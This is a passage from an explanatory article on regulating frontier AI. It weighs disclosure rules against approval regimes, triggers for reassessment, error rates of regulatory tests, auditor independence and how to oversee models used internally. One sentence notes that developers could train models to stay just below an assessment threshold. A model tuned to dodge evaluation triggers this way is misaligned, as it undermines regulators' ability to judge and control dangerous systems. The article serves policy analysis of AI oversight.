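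These figures describe a trend across many models, while a single company's models improve in steps. A model that can work for twice as long also isn't necessarily twice as dangerous. But a verdict like METR's in October, which relied mainly on the limits of Anthropic's models, needs rechecking at least every time those models improve.

Kwon and Casper suggest that new abilities, new kinds of work or patterns of worrying behaviour should trigger assessments, in addition to scheduled ones. Companies could also keep continuous records of how they change their models, for regulators to inspect. Nuclear regulators already station inspectors at power plants, where they have access to live monitoring data. Such oversight would shorten the delay, but it needs skilled inspectors, and companies could train models to stay just below whatever score triggers an assessment. A limit on the total computing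 power used to run a model internally would be easier to check, though it might not correspond closely to the danger.

### Testing approval in the same way

Approval deserves the same scrutiny as disclosure, partly because it would hold back harmless models. In a hypothetical example, a regulator reviews 100 models, of which five are dangerous. Its tests catch 80 percent of the dangerous models and wrongly fail 10 percent of the safe ones. The regulator would stop four dangerous models and approve one. It would also refuse nine or ten safe models, so about 70 percent of its refusals would be mistakes.

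That tradeoff might still be worthwhile if one dangerous model could cause a catastrophe and wrongly refusing a safe one only delayed it by a few months. It would be a bad tradeoff if most dangerous models did limited damage and the refused models would have helped to cure diseases or repair vulnerable software. Under a disclosure law, the tests would give the same results, but a developer racing its rivals would decide how to act on them. It would probably go ahead with more models than a regulator would approve, both safe and dangerous.

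The tests might also be much worse than in this example, as METR's doubts about Anthropic's methods suggest. Weak tests make disclosure less informative, but under an approval rule they could do further harm. Staff might watch a model less closely because a public body had called it safe, and the developer could cite the approval if sued later. The regulator would also need a standard to test against, and Moses observes that no current law sets a substantive safety standard that a frontier model must meet before release.

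Regulators could also grow too close to the companies. Lost Coast Outpost reported that Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors already feel "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI laboratories so they can keep working with them. Newsom's experts recommended that the state license auditors, revoke the licences of those that lose their independence, and consider assigning auditors to companies. An approval agency would need similar protection, because it would recruit from the same small field as the companies and its decisions would matter far more to them than an auditor's report. It would also need protection from politicians who wanted to reward or punish a company.

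The hardest problem with approving internal use is that a model keeps changing after the regulator approves it. Some approval proposals avoid this by leaving internal use out. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would ban the release of advanced systems that hadn't complied with a federal evaluation programme. The bill defines release as giving access to someone outside the developer. Kwon and Casper conclude that a company could run a highly capable internal system for years with little chance that officials would find out.

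A proposed California ballot measure would handle change better. According to *All Initiatives*, from the Legislative Analyst's Office, a new commission would certify frontier AI companies every year, based on their plans for preventing harms such as loss of human control. Companies would notify the commission before expanding what their AI can do, and it could delay the expansion in limited circumstances. It could also carry out audits, revoke certificates and issue emergency orders against imminent catastrophic harm.

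The commission could therefore respond to a change without approving every version of every model. It would still have to decide how large a change counts as an expansion, and for an internal model it would usually depend on the developer to report the expansion in advance.
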